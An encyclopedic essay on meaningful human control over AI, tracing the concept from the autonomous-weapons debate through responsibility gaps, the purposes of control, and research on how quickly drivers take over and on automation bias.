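# Meaningful human control over AI: reason-responsiveness and the rival accounts

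## What meaningful human control means and where the demand came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, stay in control of what AI systems do and stay answerable for it. The control has to be "meaningful" because someone can watch a system work and press the key that sets it off, yet have no real say in what happens. Diplomats, lawyers, engineers and philosophers all use the phrase, but they disagree about what has to be true of the person, the machine and the organisation around them before it applies.

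The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on.

### Article 36 and its two premises

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on the law of weapons, welcomed the pledge but thought it far too weak. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, compared the pledge with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if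 the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war. A human would still have set the mission's parameters, so the pledge, read loosely, would still hold. Article 36 wanted a stricter commitment, to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

The group listed three requirements for such control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon and why the system has proposed this object as a target. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The word "individual" also mattered because, on this view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings.

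Behind the list lie two premises. They first appeared as examples in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva. No state, the group supposed, would defend a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to anyone. Nor is a person in control who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. By 2016 the group had numbered them, in Article 36 (2016), *Key elements of meaningful human control*, and the same wording stands in a companion briefing by Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In paraphrase:

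1. It is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's prompt, without clarity or awareness about what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

These premises are hard to reject because they are weak. The first excludes zero control and the second excludes a token amount, but neither sets how much more is enough. Roff and Moyes accepted this and called the concept "a space for discussion and negotiation". They listed some factors that strengthen control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. But these all come in degrees, and Article 36 conceded that each would need its own threshold of sufficiency, which the paper did not set.

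### Why states took up a phrase that nobody had defined

The diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that many states at the convention's May 2014 meeting of experts welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it first.

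The phrase appealed to people partly because it let them postpone arguments over definitions. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons it was well received. A control requirement, unlike a ban, leaves room for weapons with some autonomous functions. People without technical training can understand it. And negotiators don't have to settle the old dispute over where "automation" ends and "autonomy" begins. UNIDIR added that there was precedent for leaving the phrase undefined, since the law of war already relies on terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

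Critics complained that "meaningful" is vague, and Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. That is a fair reply to a complaint about the adjective, but it does less to address the doubt that there is an agreed idea behind it. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". As early as 2014, UNIDIR recorded two quite different readings. Some took control to mean that an operator monitors the system and takes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack. Others thought good design and reliable functioning could be enough, even if nobody approved each target. Two delegations could therefore endorse the same sentence while disagreeing about which weapons it allowed.

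Many uncontroversial weapons already in service would also have failed one set of minimum standards raised at the 2014 meeting, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out. The United States has preferred other wording throughout, first "appropriate levels of human judgment" and more recently "appropriate care". Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* attributes the resistance to fears that current systems would face scrutiny and that reactions in combat would be slower. The same article reports that Roff herself has grown uneasy with the phrase "meaningful human control". She thinks it has come to suggest a physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general, so that an older and more harmful weapon can look preferable simply because a human pushes the button.

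States have still not settled the matter. An expert group under the convention adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to turn the group's "elements for an instrument" into treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the November conference ended with a commitment to two more years of talks and no decision on whether any resulting rules will be binding.

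### From weapons to cars, clinics and hiring

Meanwhile, the phrase had spread well beyond weapons. Abbink and colleagues introduce a handbook that applies it to automated vehicles, medical and care robots, and software that recommends or makes decisions, as well as to the military. The same worries apply there too. A driver may have too little time to take back the wheel when the automation reaches its limits. A recruitment tool can steer a recruiter who believes she is making the decision. A diagnostic system may amplify a bias in treatment, and the doctor may be unable to tell because even the system's designers can't see how it works. The European Union's AI Act addresses some of the same concerns under the name "human oversight".

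Meaningful human control is harder to specify for traffic than for weapons. The law of war requires a human being to make a legal judgement about each attack, and traffic has no obvious equivalent. A person might control whether to use the automation, which route to take, or each application of the brakes, and a demand for control over "the car" doesn't specify which. Abbink and colleagues also warn against overrating control. Their example is drunk driving, where a self-driving car removes the danger by taking control away from the driver. So finding that a system lacks meaningful human control does not settle whether people would be safer with more of it.

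### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers already described the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in the loop*, the system uses force only when a person commands it. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. With a human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and attacks without any human input. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, used the three terms to classify robotic weapons and warned that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon if the supervision is limited enough.

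Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in a system. They are a poor guide to whether the person controls anything, because being in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Article 36's button-presser is in the loop, since nothing fires without him, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why he may still lack control. He may influence one part of the causal chain while the morally weightier parts lie elsewhere. He may also lack information or options, be unable to respond appropriately under pressure, or not know what the system can do.

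In 2013, Article 36 discussed the sensor-fused shell. A commander chooses a target area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then search that area for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle, and the shell strikes the first match. The commander cannot call it back, so the human is out of the loop during the search. If the area is small and the search short, she may still know what is there, but in a large area the first match might be a tractor or a school bus. The two situations differ in her knowledge and the limits she has set, neither of which is captured by the loop terms.

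### The responsibility gap

Much of the demand for control is a demand that someone be answerable for what a machine does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use may leave no one answerable, and he called this problem the responsibility gap. We ordinarily blame people for what they could foresee and influence. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, its makers and users may be unable to foresee or influence what it does.

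Suppose a drone keeps learning from its sensor data and, after some weeks in the field, starts to treat any slow column of vehicles as a military convoy. It destroys a line of farm tractors, and people die. The engineers had tested the drone thoroughly, but before its behavior changed. The commander followed her training and had no sign of the change. If nobody was careless, there is a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because no human can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Some writers use the term more loosely. Abbink and colleagues, for example, include cases where responsibility is merely difficult to attribute.

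The looser sense includes cases where too many parties could be blamed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the software failed to brake in time and the operator failed to step in. The courts found only the operator liable, although US safety investigators also named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. The difficulty in this case is deciding how to divide the blame, and whether the operator, as the nearest human, received more than her share.

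A legislature could perhaps close the gap for compensation by declaring the commander responsible, since strict liability requires little more than a causal link. But criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that punishment without these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Abbink and colleagues make the related point that the law cannot stipulate that someone is in control just to have someone to blame.

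### Guidance control and regulative control

Philosophers debated what kind of control responsibility requires long before anyone worried about drones, because of a puzzle about free will. If every action has causes that stretch back before the agent's birth, it is hard to see how anyone could have acted otherwise, and so how anyone is to blame. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions with such causes if they govern those actions by reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from this tradition on practical grounds. If responsibility depended on a uniquely human power to escape causation, one might conclude that no one is responsible for decisions delegated to a machine. Compatibilists don't think responsibility requires such a power.

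The theory they borrow comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It uses a type of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. In one such example, Sam considers his reasons for shooting the mayor, decides to do it and shoots him. Unknown to Sam, an accomplice has planted a device in his brain that would force him to shoot if he began to waver. He never wavers, so the device never activates.

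Sam could not have brought about any other result. Most people still judge him responsible, since the device contributed nothing and he acted for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that two kinds of control usually occur together but don't have to. An agent has *guidance control* when the action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive process. Sam has this, but he lacks *regulative control*, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome.

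The theory counts Sam as responsive to reasons even though he would have fired whatever happened. It holds fixed the process that actually ran, his ordinary deliberation with the device switched off, and varies the reasons. If that deliberation would have led him to stop on learning that the mayor's child was in the line of fire, it responds to reasons, whatever the device would then have done. Some critics reply that Sam did have an alternative, since he could at least have begun to waver, and that his responsibility depends on it. Fischer answers that this alternative is too slight to ground responsibility.

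The distinction affects which AI systems count as being under human control. Suppose an officer supervises a ship's defences. The system fires only at incoming missiles, as she and the planners intend, and would hold fire if the object were an airliner. The cable to the abort button has come loose, and nobody knows. If control requires a working power to intervene, the defences are not under her control, even if every shot is right. On an account built on guidance control, they may well be under human control, because their behaviour still responds to the right reasons. If the cable were repaired but her screen went blank, she could stop any shot but couldn't tell which ones to stop, and she would be close to Article 36's button-presser.

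Sam's deliberation happens in Sam, but on the ship much of the process that responds to reasons happens in a machine. Moving from Sam to the ship therefore requires an argument for why the machine's responsiveness should count as *human* control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to give one with two conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that some human understand the system and can rightly answer for it.

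Two questions therefore apply to every account. The first is who must hold control. It could be the officer at the console, the commander who set the limits, the designers, or, as the philosopher Scott Robbins proposes, several groups who each need control over something different. The second is what counts as control. It could be a power to step in while the system runs, sound decisions before anyone switches it on, or behaviour that follows the right human reasons whether or not anyone could have stopped the system.

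## Deciding what the control is for

Who must hold control, and what counts as control, depends on what the control is for. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign every recommendation that a diagnostic system makes. If the hospital wants fewer wrong diagnoses, the signature helps only if doctors catch more errors than they introduce. If it wants someone who can answer to the patient, the doctor has to understand the recommendation well enough to explain it, even if she never changes one. If it believes patients are owed a human decision, she has to make the decision herself. A doctor could easily meet one of these requirements and not another.

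Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, complains that writers argue about who should exert control, and when, but rarely about why. She lists five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. The choice among them affects where the human belongs in the life of a system, from design and purchase through deployment to the people who feel its effects, and what that human needs to know. A user who cares only about safety may need little more than the common ways the system fails, to know when not to trust it. Someone who will bear responsibility for a decision needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about it.

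The first three purposes dominate the debate on weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, turn them into three roles that humans must keep. The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. The *accountability attractor* has the kind of control that lets a court hold them criminally responsible if the weapon does something unlawful. The *moral agency enactor* makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, so that no artificial agent does.

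Davidovic's other two purposes matter more outside war. A tool that predicts reoffending could be accurate, with equally few false alarms for every racial group, yet a prisoner up for parole might have no way to challenge his score. If the purpose is consent or fair procedure, he must have some of the control. The last purpose is institutional stability. A self-driving car might keep a backup driver who makes no statistical difference to safety because pedestrians trust the car more with her in it. Davidovic leaves open whether that is a good reason to keep her. Even if it is, it gives no reason to call the car controlled, since she is there only to reassure pedestrians.

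### Safety

When the purpose of control is safety, adding a human has to improve the results. Davidovic treats the human's role as an empirical matter. The human might approve each decision, watch over the system or only decide where to deploy it, depending on which works best. Sometimes neither approving decisions nor watching over the system will work, as when a ship has to defend itself against a swarm of drones faster than anyone can think.

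Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a human should act as a fail-safe because machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, it might still make some that any soldier would have caught. This is a good reason to want a person checking the machine's decisions, but it doesn't show that the checking will help, because people tend to trust machines too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves note that this gets worse when a person can only override a decision the machine has already made.

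Before asking whether a human can keep a weapon within the rules, one also has to settle which rules define "safe". The fail-safe role comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The philosopher Eggert (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, objects that this law permits a good deal of killing that is morally wrong. For example, it allows an army pursuing an unjust aim to harm civilians as a side effect, within limits. An operator could therefore keep a weapon within the law while it killed people who had a moral right not to be killed. Eggert considers human rights law as a stricter standard, but lawyers dispute how the two bodies of law fit together.

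An arrangement can improve safety without ensuring that anyone is responsible when it fails. Suppose a ship's defences work best when nobody can interfere with them, and thorough tests confirm this. Years later, a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed causes them to bring down an airliner. Because the navy chose the safest arrangement available, nobody may be to blame.

### Responsibility

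When the purpose is responsibility, control has to make it fair to hold someone answerable. Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control to a commander. She controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would follow if she gave it and would not follow if she didn't. They add that she must have good grounds for thinking that the actual battlefield is similar to the one she has in mind. In a crowded, fast-changing city, she may have no such grounds. If the weapon then kills civilians, she can plausibly claim that she neither knew nor intended what it would do, and a conviction for a war crime requires knowledge or intent.

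"Responsible" has several senses, though, and control that secures one may not secure the rest. Davidovic separates responsibility from accountability in the thin sense of knowing why a decision was A rather than B. A piece of software that explains the system's outputs may provide the latter, but no software can provide responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the ground more finely:

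| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | A driver, several companies and a regulator all contribute to a crash that none of them alone could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor can't tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain and justify a decision to the public | A welfare office relies on a contractor's software, and the contractor won't disclose why it went wrong |
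| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

Matthias's original responsibility gap is the first of these. The other three can arise even when nothing has gone wrong, such as when the doctor's diagnosis is correct. They can also arise when the machine doesn't learn. For example, public agencies used to leave a lot of discretion to the caseworkers who met citizens, and digital systems moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

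The remedies differ too. Enabling experts to reconstruct a system's workings after an accident does not help anyone foresee the accident, so it may do little for culpability. Sometimes people can also fairly blame someone without any such explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a commander who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable, which then unlawfully kills civilians. He is culpable because he understood the risk and took it, so the case has no culpability gap even though the weapon was very unsafe.

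When the purpose of control is to assign responsibility, Davidovic writes, even arbitrary assignments of control may do "as long as they are clear", and strict liability could treat the owner of a system as the one in "control". Abbink and colleagues explain why the law can't always assign control arbitrarily. In many areas of law, control is a *ground* of responsibility, which gives people duties beforehand and makes them answerable afterwards. International lawyers, for instance, look at the control a commander had over his subordinates before they hold him responsible for their crimes. Courts therefore need a criterion for control that is independent of the verdict anyone wants. If a legislature could declare a driver to be in control because it needed a defendant, her being in control would no longer be a reason to hold her responsible. When nobody meets the criterion, nobody is accountable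 on this ground, even if that result is unwelcome.

The criterion for control can reflect values. Abbink and colleagues accept that general principles may shape the criteria for control in a new field, and they take "meaningful" to refer to the sort of control that existing law requires before it attributes duties and responsibility. But the law may not stretch the criterion to cover a particular person.

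This leaves a sensible reading of Davidovic's remark. A hospital with two equally qualified doctors could draw lots to decide which of them supervises the diagnostic system. The chosen doctor still has real control if the hospital gives her the time, information and authority to overrule the system, but she is a scapegoat if it gives her only the title. Making the owner pay for all damage may be a good rule, but it doesn't show that the owner controlled anything. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that compensation from a state can't replace criminal responsibility, because it repairs a loss rather than condemning a person for a crime.

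Eggert raises a different doubt by arguing that control makes people responsible mainly for wrongful omissions, that is, for failing to step in and prevent the harm. A supervisor who could have stopped an attack and didn't has done something wrong, but failing to prevent a killing is not obviously the same wrong as killing. A family that wants to know who killed their son may be unsatisfied to learn only who failed to prevent it.

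### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and say that it diverts attention from *control gaps*. They define a control gap as a mismatch between an agent's actual causal control over events and the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. The agent may be a machine or a collective such as a company. For the people around a machine, a control gap is a shortfall in their control over it, whether or not someone is responsible for the result.

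The drone described earlier had learned to treat slow columns of vehicles as convoys, and it destroyed a line of farm tractors. The drone determined who died, but nothing in it functioned as a conscience, and no human filled that role. On this view, the problem was this lack of a conscience, which existed before anyone was hurt.

One argument that the idea of a "responsibility gap" is incoherent takes the form of a dilemma. A gap exists only where something that ought to be present is missing. If somebody was at fault for the deaths, there is a person to blame and so no gap. If nobody was at fault, nobody deserves blame, so no blame is missing and there is again no gap.

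The dilemma assumes that the missing thing would have to be blame that some particular person already deserves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are worried about the practice of blaming people. If designers, regulators and operators can regularly and legitimately avoid blame, they have less incentive to take care. Victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people whose anger has no proper target may look for a scapegoat. If a soldier had fired on the tractors, the families would have had someone to question, and perhaps to blame. Replacing him with a drone takes that away from them, even if no individual escapes a punishment he deserves, and it seems coherent to call that loss a gap.

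The shift to control also faces a problem that arose for an older attempt to dismiss responsibility gaps. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if people took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for AI, provided that its makers keep the risk as low as is technologically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that with unpredictable systems, the dispute is about what counts as a reasonable precaution. If engineers settle this among themselves, they may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. The definition of a control gap contains the word "should", so someone still has to decide how much moral control a drone, or the people around it, should have had.

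Control gaps are probably the better thing to look for when judging a system in advance, because an inspector can check for them before the system goes into use, whereas a culpability gap appears only after there is a harm to answer for. The new concept also fits the reckless commander, whose weapon was out of control even though everyone knew whom to blame. But control gaps are a poor replacement for the gaps in accountability. If a diagnostic system is reliable and the doctor can overrule it, she may have adequate control and still may be unable to tell her patient why he needs surgery.

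Veluwenkamp and Hindriks name four ways to close a control gap: giving artificial agents moral agency, meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. A fence around a robot could close the gap without anyone deciding what the robot does, which is fine if the worry is injury but not if the worry is that a human ought to decide. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) is less critical of the older concept of a responsibility gap. He still finds it defective, but proposes to split it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", a refined version of the old idea, and "control misalignments".

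### Dignity

When the purpose of control is dignity, a human has to make the decision, even if a machine would get better results. Davidovic reports that on most accounts a human must be the final link before a killing, and in a meaningful sense the proximate cause of the death. She thinks similar reasons could apply to decisions about the end of life or about distributing medical resources, even where safety and precision are not at stake.

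Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that even enemies in war must acknowledge each other as persons. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, he argues, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and this is profoundly disrespectful. Susanne Burri counters that a lion isn't inconsiderate when it hunts its prey, and that a robot that attacks an enemy combatant because of its algorithms is no more disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces the decision to checking whether the target is legitimate. Unlike a lion, a soldier can also ask whether to spare a legitimate target.

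Alex Leveringhaus raises a more awkward objection by distinguishing two levels of decision. Human programmers decide that the weapon will kill enemy combatants, and the weapon only selects which ones and when. Soldiers also kill people for being combatants, so he sees no special insult in the machine's part of the choice. Eggert isn't convinced, because human soldiers may have justifications, such as self-defence, that don't obviously carry over to a machine. Soldiers can also grasp what it means to take a life, even if they rarely do so in battle.

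But Eggert then asks whether human control would protect dignity, which is a separate question from whether machines threaten it. People in full control of their weapons have committed atrocities out of anger and cruelty, so a human decision does not guarantee respect. At most, control ensures that someone was in a position to show respect. This does not show that killing by machine is respectful.

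Dignity can also conflict with safety. Suppose a system allocates intensive-care beds better than doctors do, so that more patients die when doctors overrule it. Someone who cares only about safety should take the decision away from the doctors, while someone who thinks patients are owed a human decision should leave it with them and either accept the extra deaths or find a way to reduce them. Improving the interface the doctors use won't settle which of them is right.

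### Requiring everything at once

Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules for weapons that guarantee all three human roles "jointly and invariably". On this view, a weapon that doesn't preserve one of the roles is not under meaningful human control, however well it preserves the others. They avoid some conflicts by varying the required form of control with the weapon and its surroundings, so a system that intercepts incoming shells need not meet the same rule as a weapon that hunts people. In deciding what the control must contain, they argue mainly from duties and give comparatively little weight to claims that autonomous weapons would mean fewer deaths overall, or more wars. A reader who gives those consequences more weight will find the joint requirement harder to accept.

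Davidovic accepts that several purposes may lie behind one demand for control, but she wants people to say openly which is the main one. The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), edited by Mecacci, Amoroso and colleagues, leaves the matter more open. In the introduction, the editors decline to defend or settle any single notion, and say they want to bring together insights from philosophy, law and engineering across four fields of application. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose account is the most developed, are two of the six editors, so they were willing to edit a book that does not commit to it.

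In the same introduction, the editors say they want societies to keep some control over how technology develops, in addition to keeping individuals in control and responsible. The societal aim is easy to miss when thinking about operators and commanders. Individuals can have control even when their society does not. For example, every driver in a city might have excellent control over her own automated car, even though the residents never had any say in whether the city should fill up with them.

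### Whether more control is better

Eggert's most general worry is that control conflicts with autonomy. By meaningful human control she means direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. Autonomous weapons by definition attack without it, so demanding it for every such decision amounts to demanding a ban on these weapons. Better screens and training won't remove the difficulty, because the superhuman speed that makes the weapons attractive also makes them hard to control. Eggert claims that meaningful human control achieves less than its advocates suppose, but she doesn't conclude that people should give up on it.

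An obvious reply is that humans already control the weapon by choosing its targets, its limits and the moment of launch. Eggert answers that control before activation doesn't show that no control is necessary afterwards. She is right, but whether later control is necessary depends on its purpose. If dignity requires a human decision about each death, control before activation will usually come too early to provide one. If the purpose is safety, the answer depends on whether people who can intervene prevent more harm than they cause.

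The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci asks in his chapter of the handbook whether there can be "too much control". Abbink and colleagues say the chapter explores how high levels of technological control in fields such as healthcare and the military may harm people. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand report his related argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. A care home, for example, might install sensors to prevent falls. The staff could adjust every alarm and switch off any device, so they would have excellent control over the system. They would also know whenever a resident got out of bed at night, and could send someone to put her back. Giving the staff more control over the system would not help her. She might reasonably want some of that control herself, or want the staff to have less control over her.

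## Checking whether the operator can decide and intervene

Several writers on weapons hold that a system is under meaningful human control when its operator makes a real decision about what it does and can step in if it goes wrong. The care-home staff had this kind of power over their sensors, but few people who supervise an AI system have as much.

### What the operator needs

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who study military technology, list three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Finally, the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must enable effective control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre started from the control soldiers have over existing weapons,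 and their list doesn't require operators to be able to call a weapon back.

Roff and Moyes included the chance to intervene in time among their factors. Project Ploughshares reports that they also want states to set up checks for malfunctions, so that a human can step in when one occurs.

The philosopher Peter Asaro sets a stricter requirement, that a human decide on each attack close to the time it happens. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he compares killing in war with a trial. He argues that taking a life is arbitrary unless someone weighs the evidence and is able to conclude that the usual rule doesn't fit the case. In his view, neither a court nor an army can do this by writing a program in advance.

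Asaro and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which proposed the minimum standards of 2014. Under these standards, the commander or operator would have to be fully aware of the target area, think actively about each attack with enough time to deliberate, and have a way to suspend the attack quickly. As Scharre complained, many ordinary weapons would fail these standards. For example, artillery crews firing at a distant target often can't see the area and can't recall the shell.

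In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Sharkey graded supervision into five levels:

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable, and the ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets supplied by a program | Acceptable if the human really deliberates about them |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target selected by a program | Unacceptable, because people tend to accept what the program proposes |
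| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target selected by a program | Unacceptable, because the short time leaves even less room for doubt |
| 5 | Nothing, since the program selects the target and attacks | Unacceptable |

Level 3 fails even though no attack happens there without a human command. Sharkey's reason is that a person who starts with the machine's answer, he thinks, stops looking for evidence against it. If this is the reason, experiments could change the verdict, for example by showing that an approval screen reliably leads people to think carefully.

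### Five questions in order

These demands overlap enough to give a single check. An inspector can ask:

1. Information: do the relevant facts reach the operator before the harm occurs?
2. Understanding: does she know the system well enough to tell from those facts when it is probably wrong?
3. Time: can she work this out and act before it is too late to prevent the harm?
4. Authority: may she refuse or overrule the system without needing permission or being punished for it?
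5. Power to stop: if she gives the order, does the system actually stop, and is it safe once it has?

The order of the questions matters because passing one means little if the operator fails an earlier one. The ship's officer whose screen had gone blank fails the first question, so there is no need to test her abort button. The officer with the loose cable passes the first four questions and fails the last.

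An operator doesn't need an engineer's knowledge to understand a system. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) asks for "functional understanding", which it calls a key component of meaningful human control. A doctor who knows that a diagnostic system does badly on blurred scans has some of this understanding, even if she can't explain how the software works.

Authority is easy to overlook because it usually exists on paper. If a hospital requires doctors to write a justification each time they overrule the system, but asks for nothing when they agree, busy doctors will soon learn to agree. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark argues that human control is less meaningful if the operator can hand a critical function to the machine by flicking a switch, because control is then so easy to give away.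 An inspector should therefore ask what could happen on the operator's worst day, as well as how she normally uses the system.

On the fifth question, the robot arms control group requires a power to suspend an attack, while Horowitz and Scharre can accept a weapon that nobody can recall. Whether that power is needed probably depends on how much can change after the last human decision. A bullet reaches its target almost at once, so a sound decision to fire is usually enough. Enemark discusses the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. Its designers limited how long and how far it can fly, but it needs no link to a human operator. If people unexpectedly come close to the radar, it apparently has no way to avoid harming them, so a decision that was sound at launch can be wrong by the time the weapon strikes.

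### Why look at the operator

An inspector can test much of this directly by measuring how long a warning lasts, pressing the abort button, or slipping false recommendations into an ordinary shift and counting how many the operator rejects. It is much harder to observe whether a machine would respond to the right moral reasons in situations that nobody has tested.

An operator who passes this check also has regulative control at the moment of harm, meaning she can bring about a different outcome. This is valuable because designers and planners can't foresee everything. If a school group unexpectedly walks into the target area, an operator who sees them and can stop the weapon may save them.

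The parts that are easiest to observe are the least informative. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but has to test operators to find out whether they would press it in time and on the right occasions.

### How quickly drivers take back control

The most thorough research on how much time an operator needs is on automated cars, where a driver may be reading or watching a film when the car signals her to take over. The two intervals to measure are how long she takes to touch the wheel or a pedal and how long she takes to understand what the traffic around her is doing.

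*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated vehicle. The average was about 2.7 seconds, although mean times in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they had been using a handheld device and faster if the situation was urgent.

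An average takeover time can hide the slowest operators, who matter most for safety. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 drivers take control in a simulator when they felt ready, with no emergency. Even without a distracting task, their times ranged from about 2 to nearly 26 seconds. A five-second warning would be too short for the slow drivers, though some of them would no doubt hurry in an emergency. However, hurrying can make the response worse. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before a collision, and those with less time reacted sooner but generally worse.

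Awareness of traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and judged their speeds. Their accuracy on the number and positions of the cars improved with clip length up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

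At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.7 seconds, 230 metres in 7 seconds and 670 metres in 20 seconds. So a driver can have her hands on the wheel long before she knows whether it is safe to change lanes. She can still brake for an obstacle straight ahead without knowing the speed of every car. But the participants in this study were watching the road from the start of each clip, which is easier than turning back to the road after watching a film.

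Drivers may grip the wheel before they can steer steadily. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to stabilise their steering. An inspector who measures only how long drivers take to grip the wheel will therefore pass cars whose drivers aren't ready.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Someone who approves medical or military recommendations may have more time than a driver, but the extra time helps only if she uses it to check them. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it *automation bias*.

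In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students were not pilots, but later work found the same tendency in professionals. In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies mostly from healthcare. From the few that were similar enough to combine, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

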